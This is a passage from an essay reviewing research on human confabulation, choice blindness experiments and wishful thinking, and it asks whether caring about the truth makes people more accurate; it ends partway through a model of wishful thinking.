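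In the 1950s, Edwin Weinstein and Robert Kahn developed the view that these patients don't want to know they are ill, and that everybody has a motive to deny illness. They asked relatives what the patients had been like before, and *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia* summarizes their finding that patients with anosognosia had used denial to cope with trouble more often than patients who knew they were paralysed. If Weinstein and Kahn were right, these patients are mistaken partly because they care so much about being well. However, the relatives may have remembered more denial because they had just seen so much of it.

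The main alternative is that the brain fails to compare the intended movement with the actual one. A patient who decides to raise her arm, and gets no signal that it stayed down, may think she has raised it. *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* describes a test in which patients looked at drawings of everyday tasks, such as combing one's hair with one hand or folding paper with two. They judged the complexity of the tasks as well as healthy people did, but misjudged how hard the tasks would be for them. Either a wish to be well or a failed comparison would produce this result, so it doesn't settle which explanation is right. Both may also be involved, with the failed comparison making it possible for patients to deny their paralysis and the wish giving them a motive to do so.

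### Filtering and checking

Schnider has the most detailed theory of why patients such as the mother act on old memories. He thinks a healthy brain constantly calls up memories and suppresses the ones that don't belong to the present. In his patients this suppression has failed, so an old memory feels like a current fact.

He tested this with a long series of pictures, some of which appeared more than once. In the first run, people had to say which pictures they had already seen. An hour later they saw the same pictures in a new order, and had to ignore the first run and pick out only the pictures repeated within the second. Every picture was now familiar, so they had to tell whether they had already seen it in this run or only in the earlier one. Healthy people did about as well as before, and so did patients who had lost their memory without confabulating. The confabulating patients wrongly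 said "yes" much more often, and each of them declined more than anyone in the other two groups.

The filter appears to work very quickly. Recordings of electrical activity in healthy people's brains showed a distinct response 200 to 300 milliseconds after they saw a picture they had to reject, while the responses linked to recognizing a picture came at about 400 milliseconds. Schnider concludes that the brain settles whether a memory belongs to the present before the person knows exactly what she is remembering. The mother's thought that she had a baby to feed would therefore have felt current before she could question it.

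Schnider's group also followed eight patients for five years. All but one stopped confabulating, and their performance on the picture test recovered at the same time. This is good evidence for the theory, though from only eight patients. The theory also explains only some confabulation. Fairly few patients who produce momentary confabulations have a faulty filter, and only a minority of people with the typical damage develop lasting confusion about reality.

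The philosopher William Hirstein wanted to explain all confabulation, in patients and in healthy people. His *Self-Deception and Confabulation* named split-brain syndrome, anosognosia and Korsakoff's syndrome as the three conditions that most often produce it. His 2005 book *Brain Fiction* argued that two things go wrong in each case. Langdon's review of the book, *Confabulation and delusion*, explains that a "knowledge error" first produces a bad answer, and a "checking error" then lets it through. The split-brain patient, for example, lacked the information about the snow and failed to notice that he was guessing.

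This helps explain why many people with terrible memories never confabulate. They make the first error but not the second. But the term "checking error" may add little to what we already knew, that the patient said something false and didn't notice. *Brain Fiction*, a critical review in Metapsychology, says that Hirstein often leaves his mechanisms unclear.

Whether caring more would help depends on what sort of check has failed. A person who cares more can try harder at a deliberate check, such as going over a sum again, but she can hardly decide to do better at one that is over within a third of a second, before she is aware of the thought. Schnider found that his confabulating patients did no worse on ordinary tests of planning and self-control than other patients with equally severe memory loss. This suggests that they had lost a quicker, less deliberate check, at least in the cases where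 patients act on their beliefs.

One patient was so suspicious of the second run that he refused to call any picture a repetition, and so made no false claims. When the experimenters told him that correct recognitions would count as well as correct rejections, he began to say "yes" again and made the usual mistakes. He could adjust his caution to suit the scoring, but this didn't help him tell the two runs apart.

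### Why the stories are often pleasant

Neither theory does much to explain which false story a patient will tell. The psychologist Aikaterini Fotopoulou (2005) argued in her doctoral thesis, *Confabulation*, that patients' wishes help determine the story. She interviewed 10 confabulating patients and took the first 20 confabulations from each. Two raters who didn't know her hypothesis judged whether each one made the patient look better or worse than the facts did. They rated 113 as positive and 65 as negative or neutral, and could not judge the other 22.

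The preference for pleasant stories came mainly from the seven patients with damage on both sides of the brain. The three with damage on one side showed no clear preference. Ten healthy people and three patients with memory loss, who made up false memories for comparison by altering true ones, showed no significant preference either. But the confabulating patients' average rating, 4.8 on a seven-point scale, was not significantly different from the healthy people's 4.6.

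A later paper, *Is the content of confabulation positive?* (Fotopoulou, Conway and colleagues, 2008), reports a stronger result. The false memories of 10 confabulating patients were significantly more pleasant and self-enhancing than those of 10 healthy people and four patients with memory loss alone. Patients who were more depressed also told more positive stories, whereas the thesis had found no link with mood. Neither finding about mood is strong evidence, because both studies had so few patients.

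A broken filter could also produce cheerful stories even if wishes played no part. These patients had brain damage, and many had lost their independence, so almost any memory from their earlier lives would be more pleasant than the truth. However, Fotopoulou also had patients recall emotional stories, some about themselves and some about other people. They distorted the stories in self-serving ways that she could not attribute to poor memory or poor self-control. A more pleasant past does not explain this as easily.

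Schnider's group was not convinced. In *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, Liverani, Manuel and colleagues (2016) showed pleasant and neutral pictures to 19 healthy people and found the filter's electrical signal equally strong for both. They add that patients who act on their confabulations mostly follow ordinary habits, such as going to business meetings, and show no obvious preference for pleasant beliefs. But the experiment tested only healthy people, so it doesn't show whether pleasantness affects what gets through a damaged filter. Schnider had also allowed that motives might explain what a false belief is about, even if they don't explain why the patient accepts it.

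The most plausible view is that brain damage lets false beliefs through and wishes sometimes, but not always, influence which ones. One of Fotopoulou's patients dreamt about rats and later insisted that they had been in her room. Another, David, went to his mother's house because he hadn't heard from her for some time, and was upset when strangers opened the door. They had bought the house 15 years earlier, when his parents died, and had told him so several times. Believing that his mother was alive may have comforted him, but he also acted on that belief by going to look for her.

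### Whether the patients still care

David had a stake in accuracy, and so did several of Schnider's patients. A dentist repeatedly left the hospital because he thought patients were waiting at his clinic. A tax accountant walked out to catch a taxi to a meeting with the county's financial director. A young lawyer with brain inflammation searched desperately for her files because she thought she was due in court. All of them stood to lose at least time and treatment by being wrong, yet they stayed wrong. This makes them much better counterexamples than the shoppers to the claim that anyone with something at stake will get it right.

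Someone who believes that caring makes us truthful can reply that brain damage may have blunted these patients' concern. This can happen, as with the patients Babinski described who knew about their paralysis but were emotionally indifferent to it. Jarrett (2008), in *Are brain damaged people who confabulate even trying to remember?*, reports that Gian Zannino and his colleagues suggest many confabulating patients cannot select the right mental process for the task, and so may not be trying to remember at all. If so, we can't assume that they are trying to get things right and failing.

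This is hard to believe of the lawyer, who plainly cared about reaching the court. But the defender can reply that caring about the hearing is different from caring whether there is one. Healthy people who care about the first also care about the second, because someone who arrives to find no judge and no colleagues will soon wonder whether there is a hearing. Schnider's patients lack this ability to learn when something they expect doesn't happen. In one experiment, patients had to predict which of two faces would have a target on its nose. The patients who were confused about reality learned the correct face as well as other patients with memory loss, but had more trouble switching to the other face when the target stopped appearing on the first. Monkeys with damage to the same area keep responding to signals that no longer bring a reward.

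If caring includes noticing when things turn out badly and changing course, then these patients' caring is partly damaged too. Their cases would still show that strong wishes and real losses are not enough to make someone truthful, but not that a person whose concern was fully intact could be so wrong. However, Schnider reports that the orbitofrontal cortex also keeps track of neutral events with no reward at stake, so the mechanism seems to check expectations whether or not the person cares about the outcome.

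A different reply is that a damaged brain may not show how a healthy one becomes reliable. A driver whose brakes have failed won't stop, however much he wants to, but that doesn't mean wanting to stop has nothing to do with ordinary braking. This is a fair point, so evidence from these patients can't refute the claim that caring makes healthy people more accurate.

Some of the evidence comes from healthy people, though. They made few mistakes on the second run of the picture test, with no particular effort, although little depended on it. On a hard version of the test, they wrongly said "yes" more often after taking L-dopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, than after taking a drug that blocks dopamine. They seem unlikely to have stopped caring about the pictures, so this part of human reliability probably depends little on caring. But it is a narrow skill, and deciding whether a scientific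 theory is true takes months of deliberate checking, where caring has more chance to help.

### Whether confabulation can do some good

The philosopher Lisa Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, argues that confabulation can help people gain, keep and use information. She describes Henry, whose memory is impaired by damage to the front of his brain. He correctly says that he is married with four children, but he says he has been married for four months, when it has been 30 years. When asked how he could already have four children, he says they are adopted.

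Henry can't give the true account because he has lost the memories he would need for it. Bortolotti thinks that his false account at least lets him fit together what he still knows and go on talking about his life. People who doubt their memories tend to withdraw from company. If they keep talking, they hold on to some true beliefs about themselves, and other people can correct some of the false ones. Bortolotti makes a similar case for the everyday explanations healthy people give for their choices.

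In *The epistemic innocence of clinical memory distortions*, Bortolotti and Sullivan‐Bissett (2018) accept that false beliefs about the past make people less trustworthy as sources of information. They also consider the objection that listeners will eventually stop taking a confabulator seriously, and grant that this is a particular worry when the story is as obviously false as Henry's.

A more serious problem is that other people can correct a patient's false belief only if the patient accepts the correction, and *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* describes confabulating patients as very resistant to correction. The people living in David's mother's house had told him several times that she was dead, but he still came to look for her. Conversation may give Henry company without correcting what he believes about his marriage.

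## Experiments on how people explain their own choices

People without brain damage also sincerely explain their choices with reasons that cannot be right. Psychologists have shown this by setting up choices so that the experimenters knew more than the participants about what had happened. The results bear directly on ordinary people, but most of the choices hardly mattered to the participants.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

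*Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes an experiment that the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson presented as a consumer survey in a shop. Interviewers asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. When asked why, people typically mentioned qualities such as the knit or the sheerness, and nobody mentioned the position. When the interviewers suggested that position had made a difference, nearly everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance.

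Nisbett and Wilson found by accident that shoppers tended to choose garments on the right of a row, after failing to influence their choices with the garments' smell. They guessed that shoppers look along a row from left to right and wait until near the end to choose.

The stocking study shows that people can miss a cause of their choice, but it is less clear that the reasons they gave were false. A shopper may have chosen the last pair because its knit seemed finest to her. If so, her report was accurate but incomplete, because she didn't know why the knit seemed finest. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related criticism that sceptics about introspection have used the study without identifying what introspection should be expected to tell us.

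In another of their experiments, 81 students memorized pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Learning the related pairs doubled the frequency of answers such as "Tide", from 10% to 20% on average. The students remembered nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. Instead, they said that their mother used Tide or that they liked the box. Those reasons could also be true, and Nisbett and Wilson admitted that people may often have been right to think something else mattered more.

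In a third experiment, students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without the passage about the baby's messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to how moving students found the scene, yet 86% of those who had read it said that it had added to the effect. Students who hadn't read it predicted almost exactly the same. This suggests that the readers were applying a common idea about what moves people rather than observing their own reactions.

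Nisbett and Wilson deliberately chose questions that wouldn't involve people's pride. This was sensible, because vanity then couldn't easily explain the mistakes. But it also lets critics reply that the subjects didn't care whether they were right. Even so, Nisbett and Wilson conceded that some subjects may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

The researchers had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong about what influenced them. They acknowledged that they were no better at predicting these influences than their subjects were at reporting them.

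### How a choice blindness trial works

The stocking study shows that a group of people overlooked a cause, but it can't show which of them did. Perhaps one woman would have picked the same pair wherever it lay. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) complained that no experimental programme continued Nisbett and Wilson's work, even though their article was perhaps the most cited in recent research on consciousness. They proposed choice blindness as a way to continue it. If an experimenter secretly swaps what a person chose for something else, any reasons she gives for choosing the new thing are reasons for a choice she didn't make.

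*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), the first full report, came from Lund University in Sweden and used a card trick. The experimenter holds up two photographs of women's faces, and the participant points to the one he finds more attractive. Behind each photograph is a hidden card showing the other face. The experimenter lays both photographs face down and slides the card hidden behind the chosen one across the table, covering the chosen photograph with his sleeve. About two seconds after the faces disappear from view, the participant picks up the card, sees the woman he rejected, and explains why he chose her.

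Each of 120 people went through 15 pairs of faces, and the experimenter swapped the faces in three of the pairs. Two people saw through badly performed tricks, which left 354 swaps among the other 118. They reported only 46 of these, or 13%, at the time. People who could take as long as they liked to decide reported somewhat more, but no more than 27% even when the faces looked little alike. The experimenters also interviewed everyone afterwards and let anyone who claimed to have noticed something pick out the suspicious pictures. Including the swaps identified this way, people noticed at most 26% of all the swaps.

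People's explanations for swapped faces were about as long, detailed, emotional and confident as their explanations for faces they had really chosen. Some explanations referred to features that only the swapped face had. A man who picks a blonde woman and then says he chose her for her dark hair cannot be reporting his original reason. Other explanations described the original face. One participant said he had chosen a woman because she smiled, though the face he was looking at was solemn. Many explanations were so general that they could have applied to either face.

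Johansson and colleagues drew attention to the possibility that if people explain a choice they didn't make just as they explain one they did, their ordinary explanations may be invented too. But similar explanations can have different sources, just as an essay a student copied can be as good as one a student wrote herself.

When the experimenters described a hypothetical study with secret swaps to participants who had noticed nothing, 84% said they would have caught the swaps.

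### Jam, moral principles and votes

Choosing between strangers by attractiveness is a poor test of caring, since the participants weren't going to meet them. The Lund researchers later tested choices that seemed to matter more.

In a study published in 2010, researchers invited 180 supermarket shoppers to taste two jams and smell two teas. Each jar had a lid at both ends and held both jams, so the experimenter could turn it over after the first tasting and give the shopper the jam she had rejected. People noticed no more than a third of the swaps. *Choice Blindness* (2006), a doctoral thesis from Lund, had already reported this figure. Even with flavours as different as cinnamon apple and grapefruit, people noticed no more than half. Some shoppers expected to take home the product they chose, but *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection* (Vogel, 2024), another Lund thesis,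 reports that this didn't eliminate choice blindness. However, shoppers had little to lose even when they expected to keep the jam.

People usually care more about right and wrong. In a 2012 study, 160 people rated how far they agreed with moral statements on a questionnaire attached to a clipboard. When they turned the page, glue on the back of the clipboard pulled off a slip of paper and exposed reversed versions of two statements. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail might now appear to have agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenter then asked participants to read their answers aloud and explain them. Sixty-nine percent accepted at least one of the two reversals, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had just said.

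A 2013 study applied the same idea during a close Swedish general election between a left-wing and a right-wing coalition. Participants said how they meant to vote and answered questions on which the coalitions disagreed. The experimenter secretly changed some of their answers so that the total put them in the opposite camp. Participants noticed no more than 22% of the changed answers, and 92% accepted the total. When asked again about the election, as many as 48% were willing to consider changing sides. This doesn't show that they would change their votes, and politeness may have made them more willing than usual to consider switching while they discussed their questionnaires.

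A person can care about an election without caring about her position on one tax, so these two studies are weaker evidence than they seem against the idea that people know their minds on matters they care about. Vogel reports that people in both the jam study and the moral study were more likely to notice a swap when their original preference was strong. Participants also had little to gain by answering the questionnaire accurately, since no one was going to make policy from their answers.

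### Noticing a swap and saying nothing

All these experiments rely on participants to say when they notice a swap. Some may notice but say nothing, perhaps to avoid a fuss. This is called covert detection.

The most serious challenge to choice blindness is *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi and colleagues, 2025). The researchers showed 41 people 30 pairs of colour photographs on a computer and asked which photograph in each pair had been rated more beautiful in a competition. After eight of the choices, the computer showed the rejected photograph for five seconds, and the participant then had to explain choosing it. At the end, the researchers revealed that some photographs had been swapped, gave each person a sheet with all the pairs, and asked which ones had been involved.

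Participants reported 56.4% of the swaps immediately and identified 84.5% afterwards, including most of those they had not reported at the time. They wrongly picked fewer than one pair each on average, so they weren't just picking every pair. Only 10 people objected to the first swap when it happened, but 31 identified it later.

Measurements of participants' pupils gave some support to this. Pupils widen when people are surprised, and participants' pupils widened more after an unreported swap than after an ordinary trial. The widening did not clearly differ between reported and unreported swaps. It was too slight to be conclusive for the few swaps that people neither reported nor identified later, but the researchers had only 16 usable recordings of these.

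Grassi and colleagues then ran the experiment with 23 people, using black-and-white photographs of women's faces much like the ones from Lund. Participants reported 59.8% of the swaps, but afterwards they identified only 43.5%, and just 29% of those they hadn't reported. This result supports choice blindness much more. People may really miss a change of face more often, or they may have noticed it and then couldn't remember which of 30 similar pairs it was. Their pupils widened even at swaps they never reported or identified, which fits the second explanation but doesn't prove it.

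Choosing the swapped pairs from a sheet is also an imperfect measure of what people noticed at the time. Suppose a man remembers talking about a photograph of a beach, and then learns about the swaps. He decides that he would never have preferred the beach to the mountain beside it, and marks the pair. He would be right without having noticed anything during the experiment. Grassi and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. However, 30 of the 41 people in the first experiment had mentioned the changed pictures before anyone told them about the swaps, so working it out afterwards can't be the whole explanation.

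The pupil evidence is also disputed. An earlier eye-tracking study by Pärnamets and the Lund researchers found that pupils widened at unreported swaps, though less than at reported ones. Those researchers attributed this to mental effort, and Grassi and colleagues to surprise. Vogel describes the same study as finding very little difference between unreported swaps and ordinary trials. A widened pupil shows that something happened in the brain, but it may not show whether the person knew what it was.

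### Telling people to look for the swaps

Researchers can rule out covert detection by removing any reason to keep quiet. Vogel and his colleagues gave 200 people an online test with eight swapped faces. The half who knew nothing about the swaps missed 58% of them. The other half were told to expect swaps and report them, but still missed 24%.

People in the second group had little apparent reason to hide a swap they noticed, so some choice blindness is probably real, at least for strangers' faces. The comparison also gives a rough upper limit on the effect of reluctance. If the instructions didn't make anyone worse at noticing, people who noticed but kept quiet account for at most 34 of the 58 percentage points. The true figure is presumably lower, because the warning also made people look harder.

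Johansson and colleagues predicted in 2005 that most people would spot the swaps if asked to look for them. They designed their experiment to resemble ordinary life, where a person who puts down one card doesn't expect to pick up another. The design seems realistic in this respect, but it limits what we can conclude, because people may fail to check for something that practically never happens and still be able to tell what they prefer.

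The card trick and the computer also give people different reasons to doubt themselves. In Grassi and colleagues' experiment, many participants thought that they had pressed the wrong key or that the program had a fault. Someone who watches a photograph slide across a table has no such explanation, so she may trust the card over her memory. The Lund interviews support this, because hardly anyone who had kept quiet mentioned a swap when the experimenters asked general questions about whether anything had seemed odd. The newer results therefore don't show that most of the people in Lund noticed the swap and said nothing.

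People sometimes make the opposite mistake and reject what they did choose. In another of Vogel's experiments, 80 people used a mouse to choose between faces. On some trials the computer dragged the cursor to the wrong face but then showed them the face they wanted. They rejected it 59% of the time, and were very confident when they did. They seem to have concluded that a wrong movement must have led to a wrong result, which is a reasonable inference in daily life. The result suggests that people work out what they chose partly from what they see their hands do.

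### A prize and an incompetent experimenter

Grassi and colleagues also tried to make people care. They told 21 participants that every correct choice would improve their chances in a raffle for four €50 vouchers, and didn't tell the other 20 this. The first group didn't report significantly more swaps than the second.

This is weak evidence that stakes make no difference. The groups were so small that the results are compatible with a very large effect. Participants without a prize already rated their motivation at 5.6 out of 7, against 6.2 for the others, so the prize could not have increased motivation much. The raffle also rewarded people for guessing which photograph had won more votes, not for saying that the computer had shown the wrong one. Participants had a reason to complain if they thought the computer had recorded their answer wrongly, but not if they thought the swaps were part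 of the test.

Other studies suggest that people notice more changes when the choice matters to them. Grassi and colleagues cite an experiment in which children caught about 85% of swaps between familiar brands of chocolate, and another in which adults caught nearly all the changes to their answers about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam. People also notice more changes to opinions they hold strongly. But people remember familiar things better whether or not they care about them, and someone whose altered answers accuse her of misconduct has a reputation to defend. None of these studies separates either effect from the effect of caring about the truth.

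Whether people report a swap can also depend on how competent the experimenter seems. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) interrupted a computer test with a fake Windows error. An actor posing as a researcher came to fix it, and either seemed to know what he was doing or admitted that he didn't. On the next swap, 44% of those who had met the apparently incompetent researcher reported it, compared with 11% of those who had met the competent one and 13% of those who had seen no error. By the last swap, the difference between the groups was no longer significant.

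Two further experiments gave similar results. In one, the actor sat in the waiting room and gossiped about the laboratory to 41 students. In the other, 442 people online read a welcome message that made the researchers sound experienced or inexperienced. Doubts about the researchers made people more likely to report the first swap, but the effect soon faded. Even among people with reason to doubt the researchers, fewer than half reported any given swap.

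The bungler may have made people more willing to blame the computer instead of themselves, or less afraid of giving offence. The second explanation is less convincing here, because every screen had a button for saying that one had chosen or preferred the other face, and clicking it took no courage. In the second and third experiments, people who doubted the researchers were also slightly more likely to report swaps that hadn't happened. This suggests that some of them had become more inclined to suspect a mistake, not just better at noticing one.

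If politeness explained choice blindness, people who feel less social pressure should show less of it. *Choice blindness in autistic and non-autistic people* (Remington, White and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 16 autistic and 21 non-autistic adults, on the assumption that autistic people are less susceptible to social pressure. Both groups missed swaps at equivalent rates, and the researchers concluded that social demands play no part. This counts somewhat against the politeness explanation, but a study this small could easily miss a moderate difference between the groups. Autistic participants might also keep quiet for other reasons, such as thinking they had pressed the wrong key.

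### Giving reasons one knows are not one's own

During Grassi and colleagues' first experiment, ten people never reported a swap. In the questionnaire afterwards, all ten said they had noticed, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing the pictures on the screen. If we believe those eight, they explained a choice they knew they hadn't made.

Most of these ten people were probably telling the truth about having noticed. They identified an average of 6.7 of the eight swaps, as many as the participants who had spoken up, and several had described the wrong pictures before they learned what the experiment was about. Some may still have claimed to notice only to avoid the embarrassment of having missed eight swaps in a row.

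This means they knew what they had chosen, and they were not confabulating in the strict sense, because a confabulator believes her account. But they still lapsed in truthfulness. In Bernard Williams's terms, they had enough Accuracy to know that the picture was wrong, but they fell short in Sincerity, because they were told to explain "your choice of this image" and by answering let the experimenter go on thinking they had chosen it.

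It was a mild lapse. Nine of the ten said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment. If they thought their task was to defend whatever picture appeared, they were like a student arguing for the side her debate teacher assigned. The student deceives nobody, because her teacher knows the side was assigned. But the participants couldn't be sure the experimenter knew they were treating the task this way, and they didn't ask.

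The participants' behaviour is close to what Frankfurt called bullshit. They said what suited the occasion, which had little to do with their real reasons. Like his Fourth of July orator, they probably weren't trying to mislead anyone about their subject. They wanted to be good participants and get through the session, which gave them a small incentive to go along with the experiment and almost none to correct the record.

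If some participants noticed a swap without saying so, they are still examples of human unreliability for the parity objection, but of a different kind. People who miss a swap are sincerely wrong, while people who notice it and invent reasons anyway are knowingly careless about the truth. We learn little from either group about people who badly want to be right. The Swedish voters come closest, but even they lost nothing by defending the wrong answer to a stranger.

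These results also partly support critics of machines. Many of the participants who said nothing at first spoke up after several swaps. One told the experimenter that he had been unsure earlier but was now very sure that he had selected the other image. He had kept track of what he chose and how certain he was, and he reported the error when he had enough evidence. In both experiments, people were also more likely to report a swap when they had been confident in their original choice. We would expect much worse from someone who makes up reasons for whatever is in front of him.

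### When people report their reasons accurately

Choice blindness experiments can show that a reason is false, but not how often ordinary reasons are true. Researchers need an independent measure of what moved a person to find that out. One method is to have people judge many options that differ in several respects, calculate how strongly each feature affected their judgements, and compare the results with the reasons they give. If a woman rates 50 flats, and her ratings fall sharply with every extra ten minutes of commuting but hardly change with the rent, commuting matters more to her than rent, even if she says the opposite.

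Early results were discouraging. Vogel cites a 1971 review by Slovic and Lichtenstein, which included a study of 13 professional stockbrokers choosing shares. How important the brokers said each kind of information was to them correlated at only 0.34 with how much it actually influenced their choices, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The brokers had good reason to understand how they chose, since they picked shares for a living, but they may not have cared much about knowing their own method as long as the shares went up.

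Later work is more encouraging. The psychologists Newell and Shanks pointed out in 2014 that researchers often asked people about their reasons only after a long series of judgements, when they might well have forgotten them. They also noted that people may follow rules instead of weighing features. If a flat-hunter rejects everything over £1,200 a month and then picks the sunniest flat, a calculation that assumes she adds up points could make her honest description of her method look wrong. Vogel replies that people rarely object when asked for weights, which might itself show that they don't know how they decide, but most people will fill in a form even if it doesn't quite fit.

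Newell and Shanks drew on experiments by Lagnado and colleagues (2006) in which people reported very accurately what they had relied on. More recent work by Adam Morris and colleagues also supports the idea that people can often say how they weighed their options. Vogel, who thinks we mostly interpret ourselves much as we interpret other people, calls the evidence mixed and asks for better experiments.

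Careful questioning also seems to help. Marchant and colleagues describe a 2013 study by Petitmengin and others, in which an interviewer helped some participants retrace how they had made their choice. These participants detected 80% of swaps, compared with 33% for those who weren't interviewed. The interview may have taught them something about their reasons, or it may only have helped them remember the chosen face. Either way, they detected more swaps without being given a larger stake in the outcome.

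Even Nisbett and Wilson found one case of fairly good self-report. They showed students a film with the projector out of focus. The poor focus had no detectable effect on the students' ratings, and most of them correctly said so. When they ran a power saw in the corridor instead, the noise made no difference either, but 55% of the students said it had lowered at least one of their ratings.

Self-report works best for what a person consciously considered, when somebody asks soon afterwards and the options were easy to tell apart. It works badly for influences that people don't think of as reasons. Nisbett and Wilson showed students an interview with a teacher who had a European accent and was either warm or cold towards his students. Those who saw the cold version mostly found his accent irritating, and said that this had made them like him less. But students who saw the warm version mostly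 found the same accent attractive, so the first group disliked the accent because they disliked the man. An employer who turns down a candidate can probably say whether she considered his references, but comparing her decisions about many candidates would be a better way to find out whether his manner affected how she read them.

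## Experiments in which people want one answer to be true

The people who explained their choices of stockings, jam and photographs mostly had no reason to hope that one explanation was true rather than another. A woman waiting for a biopsy result, however, hopes to learn that she doesn't have cancer. Some economists think that people in her position end up with whatever belief best balances comfort now against the consequences of being wrong later. Experimenters can test this theory by varying the comfort and the consequences separately.

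### Comfort and the cost of being wrong

The theory in *Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005) starts from the fact that people enjoy good things in advance. Someone who expects to be rich next year is happier this year, whether or not the money arrives, but she may also save too little because of what she expects. Brunnermeier and Parker assume that people hold the beliefs that make their lives happiest on average, counting both the pleasure of looking forward and the results of their worse decisions. In their view, this happens unconsciously, so people don't know that their beliefs are too rosy. In the theory, a man can overrate the chance that his lottery ticket will win, but he can't believe that he will win without a ticket.

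On this theory, a little optimism usually does more good than harm, because the comfort grows in proportion to the error in a person's belief, while the harm is tiny for a small error and then grows faster and faster.

As an illustration, suppose the evidence gives the woman a probability p of bad news, but she believes the probability is p − d, so d measures how far she fools herself. The comfort benefits her by a × d, and the error harms her by s × d². As d increases, the benefit grows at the rate a and the harm at the rate 2sd, so she does best where the two rates are equal, at d = a/(2s).

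If a is 0.2 and s is 1, the best d is 0.1, so she believes the chance of bad news is 40% when it is really 50%. If errors become twice as harmful, d falls to 0.05 and she believes 45%. If comfort becomes twice as valuable instead, d rises to 0.2 and she believes 30%. If both double, d is 0.1 and she believes 40% again.

Here a is her stake in the conclusion and s is her stake in accuracy. So if we hear that someone has "more at stake", we can't tell how accurate she will be until we know which stake has grown. A more serious illness, for instance, makes bad news more frightening and delaying treatment more harmful. The woman would care more but might be no more accurate.

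Brunnermeier and Parker expect people to be more accurate when they have more to lose from a biased belief. They mention weather forecasters and people who publish gambling odds, both of whom make very accurate predictions. But this can't show that forecasters are accurate because errors would hurt them, since they also have little reason to hope for rain.

A false belief can be useful as well as comforting. In *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (2002), Bénabou and Tirole gave two reasons besides comfort for wanting to think well of oneself. People who believe in their own ability can more easily convince others of it, and they are more likely to persist with difficult work. Bénabou and Tirole put most weight on persistence.

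Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a student values a successful report at 10 and puts the burden of writing it at 4. A week ahead, she thinks it worth writing if the chance of success is above 40%. On the day, she counts future benefits at half their value, so she will start only if she thinks the chance is above 80%. If the true chance is 60%, she will do what she planned only if she overestimates her ability. The same overestimate would make her waste the day if the true chance were 20%.

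Bénabou and Tirole suppose that people inflate their opinions partly by forgetting bad news. One of their opening quotations comes from Charles Darwin, who immediately noted any fact that went against his results because he had found that he forgot such facts more easily than favourable ones. Darwin cared a great deal about getting his theory right, but he evidently didn't think that caring was enough to make him remember the unfavourable facts.

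### Threats of shocks and losses

The theory is hard to test on real patients, because they differ in what they know about their health as well as in what they hope. In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by making people afraid of a meaningless pattern. They ran five experiments with a total of 1,714 people.

In the first experiment, 60 people in Amsterdam each had one wrist wired to a machine that gave electric shocks. The experimenters adjusted the strength until the person rated the pain at 7 to 9 out of 10. A striped patch then appeared on a screen for about a seventh of a second, and the participant had to say whether the stripes leaned left or right. In some blocks of trials, left-leaning stripes meant a one-in-three chance of a shock within the next eight seconds, and in others, right-leaning stripes did. The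 participant's answer did not affect the chance of a shock, and a correct answer could earn money, so the sensible strategy was to report what they saw.

Engelmann and colleagues measured wishful thinking by comparing people's accuracy on safe and dangerous patterns. Someone who leans towards seeing the safe pattern will be right more often on safe patterns than on dangerous ones, while someone without that leaning should do equally well on both. A habit of answering "left" couldn't produce this difference, because left was the dangerous side only some of the time.

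Participants in the first experiment correctly judged 72.3% of the safe patterns and 68.6% of the dangerous ones. The later experiments took place online and used the threat of losing money. In the second, an animated money bag exploded on the screen whenever a participant lost money.

| Task | People | Possible loss | Bonus for a correct answer | Wishful thinking (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
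| Tilt of one striped patch | 60 | Electric shock | €1 or €20 | 4 |
| Tilt of one striped patch | 221 | £0.10 or £5 | £0.10 or £8 | 17 |
| Overall tilt of eight patches in a row | 426 | £1 | £0.05 or £10 | 4 |
| Whether more of 100 dots were red or blue | 407 | £1 | £0.05 or £10 | 8 |

Across all participants in these four experiments, accuracy averaged 78.1% for safe patterns and 69.8% for dangerous ones. Guessing would give 50%, so the threat cut people's advantage over guessing by almost a third. But the size of the effect depends a lot on the details, and Engelmann and colleagues don't think it predicts how much wishful thinking to expect elsewhere.

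In trials without any threat, participants' accuracy fell between their scores for safe and dangerous patterns. The threat had therefore helped them when the pattern was safe, which would not have happened if fear simply made people perform worse. The wishful thinking also didn't seem to depend on misunderstanding the task, though some participants may have thought, despite the instructions, that answering "safe" would protect them. When the experimenters asked afterwards what had caused the losses, 81% gave the right answer, and these people showed about as much wishful thinking as the rest.

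The first experiment also gives some evidence about whether people believed their answers. They had to say how confident they were, under a payment rule that made it best to answer truthfully, and their confidence shifted in much the same way as their answers. The shift was small, and much milder than the distortion in the biopsy illustration. On average, people put the chance that they had seen a dangerous pattern at 48.57%, when it was 50%.

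Wishful thinking didn't make people less accurate over the whole experiment, because what they wanted to see was there half the time. But a participant who was unsure what she had seen couldn't know which kind of trial she was in, so leaning towards "safe" was a poor bet each time. In the second experiment, when the larger bonus was on offer and the pattern was dangerous, people were right 60.3% of the time, compared with 71.2% in trials without a threat. With an £8 prize, this cost them about 87p on average.

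### Larger bonuses and larger losses

Engelmann and colleagues wrote down a version of the comfort and cost theory before looking at the effect of money. In their model, the amount of wishful thinking is

W = 2σqZ / (M + 2λ).

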